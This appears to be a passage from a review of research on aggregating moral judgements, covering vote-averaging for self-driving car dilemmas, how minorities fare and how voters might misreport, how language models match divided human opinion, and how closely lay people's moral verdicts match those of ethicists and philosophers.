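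The individual models are unreliable, because the average voter made only about 14 choices and each model has 23 weights. In simulations with ten features and 30 choices per voter, the learned models produced the correct group winner 84.3% of the time, falling to 74.6% with 20 features. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out over many voters, and they cite later work that improves the individual models by pooling information between them. Averaging can cancel random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that most voters share.

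They also concede that people may dispute whether features such as gender and profession should count at all. The averaging rule handles this objection badly, because a weight of zero can mean either indifference or a principled refusal, and the rule treats both the same way. Suppose 70% of voters give gender no weight because they think using it would be wrong, while the other 30% favour women. The average then favours women slightly, so gender will determine what the car does in any dilemma that is otherwise tied.

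### A minority that loses every decision

A smaller version of the system, with two features and two groups of voters, shows how averaging works. The features are the number of passengers spared and the number of pedestrians spared. For 70% of voters the weights are (2, 1), so a passenger counts twice as much as a pedestrian. For the other 30% they are (1, 2). The average is

*w* = 0.7 × (2, 1) + 0.3 × (1, 2) = (1.7, 1.3).

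The car must spare either all the passengers or all the pedestrians. With four passengers and five pedestrians, *x* − *y* is (4, −5), and the average score is 1.7 × 4 − 1.3 × 5 = 0.3. A positive score means the car spares the passengers.

| Passengers against pedestrians | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average score | Whom the car spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 2 | 4 | −1 | 2.5 | Passengers |
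| 1 against 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | Passengers |
| 4 against 5 | 3 | −6 | 0.3 | Passengers |

The minority would spare the pedestrians each time and loses each time. A separate majority vote on each dilemma would have the same results.

Averaging and voting can give different answers, however. With two passengers and three pedestrians, the majority's score is 1 and the minority's is −4, so the average is −0.5 and the car spares the pedestrians, against the wishes of 70% of voters. The minority wins because its preference is much stronger. Whether that is an advantage depends on what the weights measure. In Noothigattu and colleagues' model, voters get larger weights when their choices follow the features more consistently, which is not the same as caring more about the result.

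### How often a minority prevails

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how often a minority gets its way under this rule. They assume that:

- there are two groups, and the minority's share of the population, α, is less than half;
- everyone within a group has the same preferences;
- people report their weights directly, so there is no estimation error;
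- every weight vector has length 1, so nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers;
- the dilemmas are random, with the difference between two outcomes equally likely to point in any direction.

The groups then disagree on a share of dilemmas equal to the angle between their weight vectors divided by 180°. If both answer honestly, the minority wins a share of those disputes equal to the angle between the average vector and the majority's, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. The table applies this formula to minorities of 30% and 10%.

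| Share of dilemmas in dispute | Disputes a 30% minority wins | Disputes a 10% minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29.4% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 25.8% | 7.0% |
| 80% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| 95% | 3.9% | 0.7% |

The minority always wins less than its proportional share of disputes, and the shortfall grows with disagreement. A minority that disagrees with the majority about nearly everything has the most to lose, but wins almost no disputes. In the example with passengers and pedestrians, the groups' vectors are about 37° apart, so the minority would win roughly 29% of disputes over random dilemmas. It won none of the three in the table because those dilemmas were not random, and real accidents wouldn't be either.

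Minorities still do better under the formula than under majority labels. If a population has two groups and everyone within each group agrees, a majority vote on each case settles every dispute in the larger group's favor. Feffer and colleagues say that the problems they identify persist when people within a group differ, but their theorems concern the simplified population, and they don't measure the effect in the Moral Machine's own data.

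### What happens when people answer strategically

People who know how a system will use their answers may misreport their preferences. In the example, the minority could report (−1, 2), as if it wanted passengers to die. If the majority still answers honestly, the average becomes (1.1, 1.3), and the car now spares the pedestrian when it must choose between one passenger and one pedestrian.

The majority can respond by reporting about (2.24, 0.05), as if pedestrians hardly mattered. The average is then about (1.26, 0.63), which again counts a passenger twice as much as a pedestrian. The car now follows the majority's true preferences in every dilemma, including the one with two passengers and three pedestrians that the minority won when everyone reported honestly. Neither group can do better by changing only its own report, so this is a pure strategy Nash equilibrium.

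Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always find such a response, whatever the minority reports, so the majority wins every dispute whenever an equilibrium of this kind exists. It exists only if the angle between the groups' true vectors is smaller than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which is about 155° for a 30% minority and 125° for a 45% minority. At larger angles, at least one group always has a reason to change its report, so the result never settles.

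The proof treats each group as a single player. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members don't need to coordinate, as long as each knows the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. That is a lot to know. Visitors to the Moral Machine also had little reason to lie, since no car used their answers. People would have a serious incentive to lie if a manufacturer promised to follow the results of a poll.

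The alternatives also have faults. If the middle value of each weight is used instead of the mean, nobody in this two-group setting gains by exaggerating. But the middle value always belongs to the majority, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another method, random dictatorship, picks one voter by lottery and applies that voter's weights. It gives people no reason to lie, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of getting its way. But if the lottery is held only once, for all cars, one group wins every dispute. Economists have also objected that the method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the winner.

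Feffer and colleagues do not recommend any of these as a complete answer, and suggest that people may need to discuss their differences as well as vote. In a plain-language summary with the same title, Feffer (2023) adds that a real car might have other options, such as alerting the pedestrians. If a poll leaves out such an option, no method of combining the votes can select it.

### What a single label leaves out

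Majority voting gives the same kind of label to a case on which people split 51 to 49 and one on which they split 99 to 1, although the first label is far less reliable. If 51% of a population favours an answer, a random poll of 1,000 people will find a majority for the other answer about one time in four. If 99% favour it, this practically never happens.

Losing the size of the majority also affects how researchers score AI systems. Suppose two systems get the same score because each matches 95 out of 100 labels. One misses five cases with a 99-to-1 split, so it contradicts almost everybody five times. The other misses five cases with a 51-to-49 split, so it agrees with nearly half the public each time. The size of the majority also matters to anyone who treats majority opinion as evidence of the right answer, which the jury theorem justifies under certain conditions.

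Keeping the count for each case solves these problems, but it doesn't show who loses. If ten cases all split 51 to 49, the same 49% of people may lose every time, or different people may lose each time. The first pattern is much harder to defend as a way to make public decisions, and detecting it requires records that link each person's answers across cases. Noothigattu and colleagues had such records, but their averaging removed the information about who lost repeatedly.

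A distribution of opinions also doesn't settle whether a self-driving car should swerve. It is more useful to an adviser, who can tell someone that people are divided and why.

### Language models on agreed and divided cases

Many people now ask language models for moral advice. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models reflect divided opinion, using 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that also supplied Scruples. The study kept every commenter's verdict, reduced to acceptable or unacceptable, and used a language model to rewrite the stories so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise them or side with the narrator.

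The researchers asked each of ten models about a dilemma once for every human verdict on it, then compared how often the people and the model called the act acceptable. If 55% of people find an act acceptable and a model calls it acceptable in 90% of its answers, the gap is 35 percentage points.

The average gap between models and commenters ranged from 22 points, for a panel that combined answers from all ten models, to 34 points for the weakest single model. OpenAI's models averaged about 25. The models matched commenters well when at least 90% of them agreed. On dilemmas that divided commenters almost evenly, the gap was about 30 points for the panel and 34 for OpenAI's models, which often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

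A system that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap equal to the size of the minority, which is 5 points on a 95-to-5 case and 45 points on a 55-to-45 case. The dilemmas are spread evenly over five bands of agreement, from 50–60% up to 90–100%, so the system's average gap would be about 25 points, no better than that of OpenAI's models.

The models' explanations also covered a narrower range of values. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in people's and models' explanations into 60 categories, such as autonomy, honesty and care. The ten most common categories made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

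These results come from one English-language forum. The models included GPT-4o-mini, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, which all have newer successors, so the size of the gap may be different today.

Prompting can also bring the models closer to the forum's spread of opinion. When the researchers gave the models sets of values sampled from those that people mention on similar topics, the average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and on 300 new dilemmas it fell from 24 to 11. But it takes many answers to reproduce a spread, and a person asking for advice usually sees only one. Russo and colleagues therefore tried merging several perspectives into a single reply. In a test, 100 participants rated these replies as better at reflecting different views, but preferred them to ordinary replies only 51.6% of the time.

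## Studies in which lay people and ethicists gave similar answers

Few studies have given lay people and ethicists the same cases and counted how often their verdicts match. Most of the apparent evidence that the two groups usually agree comes from studies that measured something else, such as which details sway each group or how highly lay people rate an ethicist's advice.

### Where the claim comes from

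The claim that lay people and ethicists give similar answers doesn't seem to come from any one study, and its earliest versions were arguments. In 1951 Rawls credited ordinary people with moral insight, but he did not survey them or compare them with philosophers.

According to The Outline, researchers at Duke University argued that an AI system combining many people's moral views might be morally better than any individual human. If so, it could also be better than any individual ethicist. But this is a prediction, and a system that improved on ethicists would sometimes have to disagree with them.

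In their 2021 paper on Delphi, Jiang and colleagues compare moral judgement to guessing the number of marbles in a jar, where one guess may be far off but the average of many tends to be closer. They say that people who believe in objective moral truth could argue this, but don't commit themselves to it. Nobody can check a moral verdict by counting, as they could with the marbles, so anyone who wants to test the crowd's moral judgement needs another standard, and ethicists' verdicts are an obvious candidate.

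Later versions of the claim rest on data, but often from only one of the two groups. Küchenhoff, Doerflinger and Heinzelmann (2022), in *The genetic technologies questionnaire*, surveyed lay people and compared their answers with ethical theory. Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, surveyed philosophers but no lay people, and found that philosophers who favoured different moral theories judged drivers similarly. They concluded that this strengthens the case for "broad societal agreement" about traffic.

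At least six studies from 2022 to 2026 appear to support the claim. Three of them collected answers from both lay people and ethics experts, but none reports how often the two groups reached the same verdict.

### Counting the matches

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases on which two groups give the same verdict. Suppose lay people and ethicists each judge 100 acts, and each group calls 90 of them wrong.

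| | Ethicists say wrong | Ethicists say acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Lay people say wrong** | 85 | 5 |
| **Lay people say acceptable** | 5 | 5 |

The groups give the same answer on 90 of the 100 cases, an agreement rate of 90%. But two groups that condemn nearly everything will often agree even if their verdicts are unrelated. Each group calls 90% of the cases wrong, so if their answers were independent, both would say "wrong" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and "acceptable" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and they would agree on 82%.

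Chance-corrected agreement removes this effect. The usual measure for two sets of answers, Cohen's kappa (κ), divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The bottom row of the table shows why 0.44 is fairly low. Ethicists accepted only five of the ten acts that lay people found acceptable, so someone who relied on lay opinion to learn which acts ethicists permit would be wrong about five of those ten.

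The same agreement rate can mean much more with a different mix of cases. If each group called half the acts wrong, chance agreement would be 50%, and a 90% match would give a kappa of 0.80. If ethicists condemned all 100 acts and lay people condemned 90, the match would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0. Researchers can therefore raise the agreement rate just by including many obviously wrong acts.

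A few cases can change kappa a great deal, however, when the answers are lopsided. In the example, four more matches out of 100 would raise it from 0.44 to 0.67, as long as each group still condemned 90 acts. Readers have the best chance of seeing what happened when a study reports both measures and the full table.

Individuals often disagree even when they aren't divided into experts and lay people. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people chose between two actions in each of 100 dilemmas. In one set of decisions, two of them made the same choice 65% of the time, which gives a kappa of only 0.30 because they would have matched about half the time by chance. All three agreed far more on what would benefit the person described in the dilemma (kappa 0.92). A gap between lay people and ethicists is hard to interpret unless researchers also measure disagreement within each group.

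Comparing only the majority answers of lay people and ethicists can hide a large disagreement or exaggerate a small one. If 55% of lay people and 95% of ethicists call an act wrong, the majorities match, but a randomly chosen lay person and ethicist would give the same answer only about 55% of the time. If 51% of lay people and 49% of ethicists call it wrong, the majorities differ even though the two groups are nearly identical.

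A dataset that pools experts with lay people and stores only the majority label cannot be used to compare the two groups. One criticism of majority voting that Fraser and colleagues list is that it masks differences between expert and lay judgements.

### Giving the same verdict and being swayed by the same details

Experiments on moral judgement often measure how much a detail changes people's ratings, not whether groups agree. For example, the brother might lie about the portrait to be kind, or because he hopes his sister will embarrass herself by showing the picture to people. If lay people rated these lies 9 and 6 for acceptability on a scale from 1 to 10, and ethicists rated them 5 and 2, the change in motive would lower both groups' ratings by 3 points, but lay people would still rate each lie 4 points higher than ethicists did.

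The brother's motive changes both groups' ratings by three points in the same direction. But if a rating above the midpoint of 5.5 counts as "acceptable", lay people accept both lies and ethicists reject both.

Lay people and ethicists can also give the same answer for different reasons. Both might accept a kind lie about a sister's picture, lay people because it spares her pain and ethicists because nothing important depends on her knowing the truth. If she then enters the picture in a competition, their verdicts would no longer match, because the ethicists' reason no longer applies but the lay people's still does. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) looks for such differences between people and language models by comparing their reasons as well as their verdicts. The same method would suit a comparison of lay people and ethicists.

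### How ethicists and students judge drivers

Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, in *Goodness behind a wheel* (September 2026), come closest to giving lay people and ethicists the same cases. They ran one experiment with ethicists and another with students, both about ordinary, low-stakes driving. The experiments tested a model in which people judge a situation by the character of the person acting (the emphasis of virtue ethics), whether the act follows the rules (deontology), and how things turn out (consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism).

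In one scenario, a parent in a hurry drives a child to school. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision. In the other, a man takes a cat to the vet. He is either kind or cruel to a stray dog, follows or breaks a traffic rule, and arrives safely or has an accident. Each scenario therefore has eight versions.

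The researchers recruited ethicists by emailing nearly 4,000 scholars who had submitted work to a prominent bioethics journal. Of the 796 who took part, the researchers kept 457 after removing incomplete surveys, surveys with answers that barely varied, and suspected bots. Submitting a paper is a loose test of expertise, since the journal may have rejected it.

About half of these ethicists read the scenarios and the rest watched computer-generated videos of them. Each person judged one version of each scenario, rating from 1 to 10 how acceptable the driver's action was to them personally and to society. The two ratings were so similar that the researchers averaged them.

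In the second experiment, 146 university students with no formal background in moral philosophy each judged 15 videos in a room with a 360-degree screen. The videos were drawn from the two original scenarios and three new ones. Their personal and social ratings differed enough for the researchers to analyse them separately. The table shows how many points each feature added to the average rating.

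| Feature | Ethicists reading text | Ethicists watching video | All ethicists | Students, personal rating | Students, social rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character instead of bad | 1.06 | 3.72 | 2.39 | 3.27 | 2.83 |
| Following the rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | 1.66 | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Good outcome instead of bad | 1.97 | 0.13 (not significant) | 1.05 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

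Character mattered most in both experiments. Its effect, measured by Cohen's *d* (the difference divided by the typical spread of ratings), was 1.21 among ethicists and 1.16 among students, on both ratings the students gave. Psychologists often call anything above 0.8 large.

The two groups' reactions probably differed more than the two figures do. The students saw only videos, while the ethicists' 1.21 combines 0.50 from those who read the text with 1.88 from those who watched videos. The ethicists' overall figure would have been lower if more of them had read the text, even if nobody's views had changed.

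The result for rules also depends on averaging. Overall, ethicists rated rule-followers only 0.14 points above rule-breakers, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was small because ethicists who watched videos preferred the driver who obeyed the rules, while those who read the text preferred the driver who broke them. The students preferred rule-followers.

Cecchini and colleagues did not expect the readers' preference for rule-breakers and admit they have no compelling explanation for it. They suggest that readers may have seen a minor violation as merely breaking a convention, or imagined circumstances that excused it. They also note that the drivers' characters were extreme (an abusive parent, for example), which may have drawn attention away from everything else, including whether the driver stopped at a yellow light.

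### Why the two experiments can't be read as one comparison

The fairest comparison is between the students and the ethicists who watched videos. In both groups, good character raised ratings by about three points or more, and following the rules raised them by one or two points at most. Outcomes had a modest effect on the students' ratings and no detectable effect on these ethicists' ratings. The groups may really differ here, but Cecchini and colleagues did not test whether they did, and they changed several other things between the experiments.

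Apart from the screen and the three extra scenarios, the most important change was the number of versions each person saw. Each ethicist judged two drivers, while each student judged 15 and could compare them. Someone who watches one driver stop at a light and another speed through it is more likely to notice the rule. The students also took part for course credit, and students at one large university represent the general public poorly.

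The researchers also left out the versions in which everything was good or everything was bad. In the six that remained, drivers who followed the rules had a bad character twice as often as a good one. The main analysis can adjust for this imbalance because it estimates all three effects together. But the imbalance may help explain a puzzling result from a follow-up analysis, in which students with deontological leanings rated the rule-following versions slightly below the rule-breaking ones. They may have been reacting to the drivers' characters.

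The overall level of the ratings is another reason for caution. Ethicists who watched videos gave an average rating of about 4.1 out of 10, while students averaged 5.7 for personal acceptability and 5.2 for social acceptability. The students may have been more lenient, or the extra scenarios, such as a man driving his pregnant wife to the hospital, may have given drivers better excuses. No one can calculate an agreement rate from the published averages, because the two groups judged different sets of cases and nobody gave a yes-or-no verdict.

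### The same scenarios with a different result

The ethicists' view of rules was less stable than a single experiment could show. A year earlier, Pflanzer and colleagues had used nearly the same written scenarios with 274 philosophers, all of whom had at least a master's degree in philosophy. They recruited the philosophers through a philosophy mailing list and university departments in the United States and Canada.

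All three features affected these philosophers' ratings, and rule-keeping had the largest effect. They rated versions in which the driver followed the rule 2.73 points higher than versions in which the driver broke it. In the 2026 experiment, ethicists who read the text rated rule-followers 1.37 points lower than rule-breakers. The two results differ by about four points on a ten-point scale, more than any gap between ethicists and students in the table.

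Some of this may reflect who took part, since philosophers and authors in bioethics are different groups. Results also differed between scenarios. In the 2025 data, the three features and the philosophers' theoretical leanings together explained about half of the variation in ratings of the school run, but about 8% for the trip to the vet. When Pflanzer and colleagues analysed the school run alone, character and rule-keeping had effects of similar size. An abusive parent who obeyed the light scored 4.7, and a caring parent who ran the light scored 4.6.

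Whatever the cause, a researcher who treated ethicists' reactions as the standard for judging the public would have concluded from the 2025 philosophers that good judges favour rule-followers, and from the 2026 readers that they do the opposite.

Both studies also report that ethicists who favoured different theories gave similar answers. The researchers asked participants how much weight they give to considerations such as motives, duties and happiness, then sorted them into virtue ethicists, deontologists and consequentialists. The groups did not differ significantly in how much character, rules or outcomes changed their ratings. Cecchini and colleagues take this as support for programming automated vehicles with shared ethical judgements.

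This evidence compares ethicists with each other, so it doesn't show that they agree with lay people. It also doesn't show that individual ethicists gave the same ratings. Pflanzer and colleagues found more variation within the theoretical groups than between them, so philosophers differed, but their favourite theories didn't explain the differences. Some philosophers may also have been put in the wrong groups. In the 2026 study, the answers did not fit the questionnaire's three categories well, and such mistakes would make real differences between the theories harder to detect.

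### Comparing lay people with ethical theory

Küchenhoff and colleagues surveyed only lay people, and tested whether their judgements about genetic technologies followed principles that ethicists have written about. They drew predictions from the applied ethics literature, registered them in advance, and tested them on 300 people chosen to match the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. About half the participants judged uses of genetic technology, and the others judged similar uses of conventional technology, such as vaccines and fertilisers.

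One prediction was that editing embryos' genes would seem worse than editing adults' genes, because adults can consent and embryos can't. Another was that people would be more accepting of gene editing when the benefit was greater. Ratings ran from 1 (morally bad) to 6 (morally good).

| Use that theory favours | Average rating | Use that theory favours less | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 4.41 | Genome editing | 3.78 |
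| Editing the genes of adults | 3.85 | Editing the genes of embryos | 3.19 |
| Editing genes to prevent a fatal disease | 3.94 | Editing genes to prevent influenza | 3.44 |
| Editing crops to fight world poverty | 4.68 | Editing foods to improve their taste | 3.60 |

All four differences were statistically significant and in the predicted direction. Küchenhoff and colleagues conclude that lay judgements in this area are coherent and align with ethical theory. They contrast this with a long-standing worry among empirically minded philosophers that neither lay nor expert judgements follow the norms of morality and rationality.

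These results show that lay people respond to considerations that ethicists regard as important, but they are weak evidence that the two groups reach the same verdicts, partly because the predictions are uncontroversial. Almost any moral theory implies that, other things being equal, preventing a deadly disease is better than preventing a milder one. A survey finding that the public agrees doesn't show whether the public is utilitarian or deontological, or which side it would take where the theories conflict.

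The predictions are also about how practices rank relative to each other. An ethicist can rank genetic testing above genome editing whether they approve of both or condemn both. The average rating for editing embryos was slightly below the midpoint of 3.5, so participants leaned against it. Finding out whether ethicists lean the same way would require surveying them.

Participants rated spending public health funds on expensive gene therapies at 3.27 and on expensive chemotherapies at 4.40. Küchenhoff and colleagues interpret this difference as concern for social justice. But a principle of fair access to medicine doesn't by itself favour chemotherapy, and participants might have trusted the more familiar treatment. When researchers choose the theory and also decide which answers fit it, lay people can appear to agree with ethicists on questions that no ethicist has answered.

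### Comparing lay answers with an expert's text

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected answers from both experts and lay people in *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?* Their dataset has 196 dilemmas, mostly from research and engineering ethics, each with an expert opinion. The experiments use 51 of them, on questions such as who deserves credit as an author and how to handle a conflict of interest. The main aim was to test language models, but four non-experts also answered each dilemma as a baseline.

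The researchers scored answers by how closely their text resembled the expert's. They first had language models reorganise each expert opinion under five headings, such as the key factors in the case and proposed ways to resolve it. Lay answers were too short to divide up, so the researchers compared them on the key factors only. The score combines four measures. A comparison of meaning makes up a little over half of the total, and the other measures include the number of small edits needed to turn one text into the other.

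Lay people scored well below the language models on the measures based on wording, but about the same on the measure of meaning. Du and colleagues interpret this as a sign that lay people have sound moral intuitions but express them in a less structured way.

This kind of score can't show whether a lay person and an expert would decide the case the same way. "The student did the analysis, so she should be an author" and "The student did the analysis, but she should not be an author" are alike in wording and topic but give opposite verdicts. A lay person who writes "Yes, put her name on it" agrees with an expert who reaches that conclusion after four paragraphs, though the two texts have little in common. The researchers could have extracted a recommendation from each answer and counted the matches, but they didn't design the scoring to do that.

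The dataset is also limited as a record of what ethicists think because it gives only one expert opinion for each dilemma. A second expert might have reached another conclusion, so a lay answer that differs from the recorded opinion may still match what most ethicists would say. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes the same problem in MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give medical ethics advice from one ethicist's answers. The program needed a definite answer to each training case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists do disagree about cases, principles and entire theories.

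### Rating an ethicist's advice

In some of the best-known studies, lay people compare an ethicist with an AI system. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column written by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found no significant difference in nuance between the two sources.

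The Decoder's headline overstates the findings. The participants rated how good the advice seemed, so Dillion and colleagues write of "perceived" expertise. Showing that the AI system reasoned better would require an independent standard of good moral reasoning, which lay people's ratings can't provide.

The ratings also don't show whether lay people agree with Appiah. A reader who agrees with him that the brother should admit the portrait is bad might still give him a lower score than an AI system that offers the same advice more warmly. Another reader might think the brother should keep quiet but give Appiah top marks for a thoughtful argument. Ratings of how correct the advice is come closer to measuring agreement, but they still depend on both the recommendation and the argument for it. To measure agreement directly, researchers would have to ask people what the brother should do before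 showing them any advice, then compare their answers with Appiah's.

Other studies suggest that ratings of moral advice depend on more than its content. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations written by undergraduates and by GPT-4, without saying which were which. A reply to that study, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's apparent advantage to its writing style. *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed more with a justification when they believed a human had written it, whoever the real author was.

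### Lay people and experts as judges of the same advice

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave lay people and experts the same rating task. Their pilot study, in autumn 2023, compared Appiah's advice on 20 dilemmas from his column with GPT-4's. The researchers showed GPT-4 one of his replies as an example, to reduce the effect of differences in style. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 members of a panel of academics and clergy with experience in ethical questions. This definition of expertise is broader than the one in the traffic studies, since a pastor may advise people on moral problems every week without having published on ethics.

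Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing the source. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on average, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the results were similar in all three groups. Other participants saw both pieces of advice and chose the one they found more useful. The people recruited online chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the business students 51.3%.

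Lay people and experts had similar preferences overall, but only 11 experts chose between replies. Their choices are consistent with a clear preference for either source, so experts could still differ greatly from lay people.

Similar percentages would also not show that the groups preferred the same replies. Lay people might have preferred GPT-4 on questions about family and Appiah on questions about work, while experts preferred the opposite. If the two groups' choices were unrelated, a lay person who chose GPT-4 59.6% of the time and an expert who chose it 55.5% of the time would pick the same reply in about 51% of cases, close to the 50% expected if both chose at random. Checking whether they agreed more often than this would require comparing their choices on each dilemma. Even frequent agreement would show only that they found the same advice useful, and both replies to a dilemma may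 recommend the same action.

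## Questions on which ethicists and the public differ

Ethicists and other people seem to disagree about sacrificing one person to save five, eating meat, paying for organs and choosing accident victims by age. In the survey on meat, every group answered the same question at the same time. The other comparisons rely on separate surveys with different wording, answer options and participants, and any of these differences can create or hide a gap.

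### Diverting a trolley and pushing a man

The two runaway-streetcar dilemmas put to Delphi are versions of the trolley problem. In one, a bystander can save five people by diverting the streetcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 people who visited the Moral Machine website between June 2017 and March 2019 and chose its "Classic" mode, which has trolleys instead of driverless cars. For each dilemma, visitors chose between two pictures in answer to the question "What should the man in blue do?" On average across the countries, 81% chose to divert the trolley away from five people and onto a side track where it would kill one. When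 the side track looped back towards the five, so that the trolley would spare them only because it hit the one person and stopped, 72% chose to divert it. Only 51% chose to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Support for sacrificing the one person fell in this same order in every country.

In autumn 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked professional philosophers what one ought to do in the first two dilemmas. About 1,740 answered each question. The results page *Trolley problem* shows that 63% accept or lean towards diverting the trolley and 13% towards leaving it alone. *Footbridge* shows that 22% favour pushing the man and 56% oppose it. Many of these philosophers specialise in fields other than ethics, such as metaphysics.

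The philosophers also had more answers to choose from. Nearly a quarter gave some other reply, such as that they were undecided, that the question was too unclear or that there is no fact of the matter. The table adjusts for this by leaving these philosophers out of one column and assuming in the last column that all of them would have sacrificed the one person if forced to choose.

| | Website visitors | Philosophers, all answers | Philosophers who chose one of the two acts | Philosophers, highest possible share |
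|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | 81% | 63% | 83% | 87% |
| Push the man | 51% | 22% | 28% | 44% |

The answer options could account for the whole difference on diverting the trolley. Leaving out the other replies turns an 18-point gap into a 2-point gap in the other direction. On pushing the man, leaving them out only reduces the gap from 29 points to 23. Even if every philosopher who gave another reply would have pushed him, the share of philosophers willing to push would still be 7 points below the share of visitors.

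Some of that remaining gap may come from who took part. Of the roughly 20,000 visitors who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. Awad and colleagues mention other research in which about 45% to 60% of people born after 1990 accepted sacrifices like the one on the footbridge, so the visitors' youth may have raised their figure. Nationality probably narrows the gap, because more than half of the philosophers worked in the United States, and American visitors were among the most willing in the West to sacrifice one person. A comparison limited to Americans might therefore show a larger gap.

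The lay figure also depends heavily on the question. Kahane and Shackel (2010), in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, cite an experiment in which 69% of lay people judged it wrong to act in dilemmas like the footbridge. The other 31% presumably thought it permissible, but only 8% said they would do it themselves. Kahane and Shackel note that the rest may have been squeamish, or may have thought the act permissible but not required. The 31% is close to the philosophers' 28%, so by this measure the two groups would seem to agree about the footbridge, although calling an act permissible is weaker than saying one ought to do it.

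### One verdict, several reasons

Philosophers who pick one of the two acts divert the trolley about as often as the website's visitors do, but this doesn't show that the visitors are utilitarians. A utilitarian diverts it because they believe that only total welfare matters and that five deaths are a greater loss than one. Other people may divert it for reasons that a utilitarian rejects, so they may reach a different verdict in the next case. The table gives three possible reasons and what each implies if nothing else is at stake.

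| Reason for diverting the trolley | Push the man off the bridge? | Divert the trolley if the one person is your sister? |
|---|---|---|
| Only total welfare matters | Yes | Yes |
| A death is acceptable as a side effect, but not as a means | No | Yes |
| Five strangers outweigh one, but family comes first | Yes | No |

Many people, including many philosophers, change their verdict between the two trolley cases. In Awad and colleagues' sample, an average of 81% would divert the trolley and 51% would push the man. Everyone answered all the dilemmas, so at least 30% would divert the trolley but not push the man. In the PhilPapers survey, 1,060 philosophers favoured diverting the trolley and took a side on the footbridge case, and 690 of them opposed pushing.

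Kahane and Shackel argue that many different sets of moral beliefs can lead to the same verdict, especially when people also differ about the facts. They doubt that most lay people hold anything as systematic as a moral theory. The dilemmas can also mislead researchers. In one dilemma from a widely used set, a young architect could push a hateful boss off a building and everyone would think it was an accident. A person who approves may be thinking of the architect's own comfort, which has little to do with maximising welfare. Five moral philosophers classified the dilemmas in this set and found that fewer than half of those with moral content involved a conflict between better overall consequences and a duty.

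*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the questionnaire on utilitarianism that Fraser and colleagues later gave to Delphi. One part measures willingness to harm somebody for the greater good, and the other measures equal concern for everyone's welfare, including that of distant strangers. In the general population, a person's score on one part did not predict their score on the other. People with mild psychopathic traits were more likely to accept such harm, while religious people were more likely to show equal concern. Moral philosophers who scored high on one part, however, tended to score high on the other.

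This difference matters for charity. Strict utilitarianism asks people in rich countries to give away much of their income. Kahane and colleagues put the median British donation at £168 a year, while a tenth of a median salary would be about £2,700. A moral philosopher who accepts pushing the man in front of the trolley probably also thinks that people should give far more to strangers. The same inference doesn't hold for lay people, so finding that they agree with philosophers about trolleys would not show that they agree about charity.

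### Eating meat

Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed professors at universities in five US states in February and March 2009 for *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011). They received replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, 58% of those they contacted. They identified ethicists by the research interests on their academic web pages.

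The professors rated "regularly eating the meat of mammals such as beef or pork" on a scale from 1 (very morally bad) to 9 (very morally good), with 5 as neutral. They also reported what they ate. The last row of the table gives their answers to another survey question, about professors who do not consistently reply to students' emails.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
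| Rated regularly eating mammal meat as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Average rating of eating it | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Said they had eaten it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Rated not replying consistently to students as bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |

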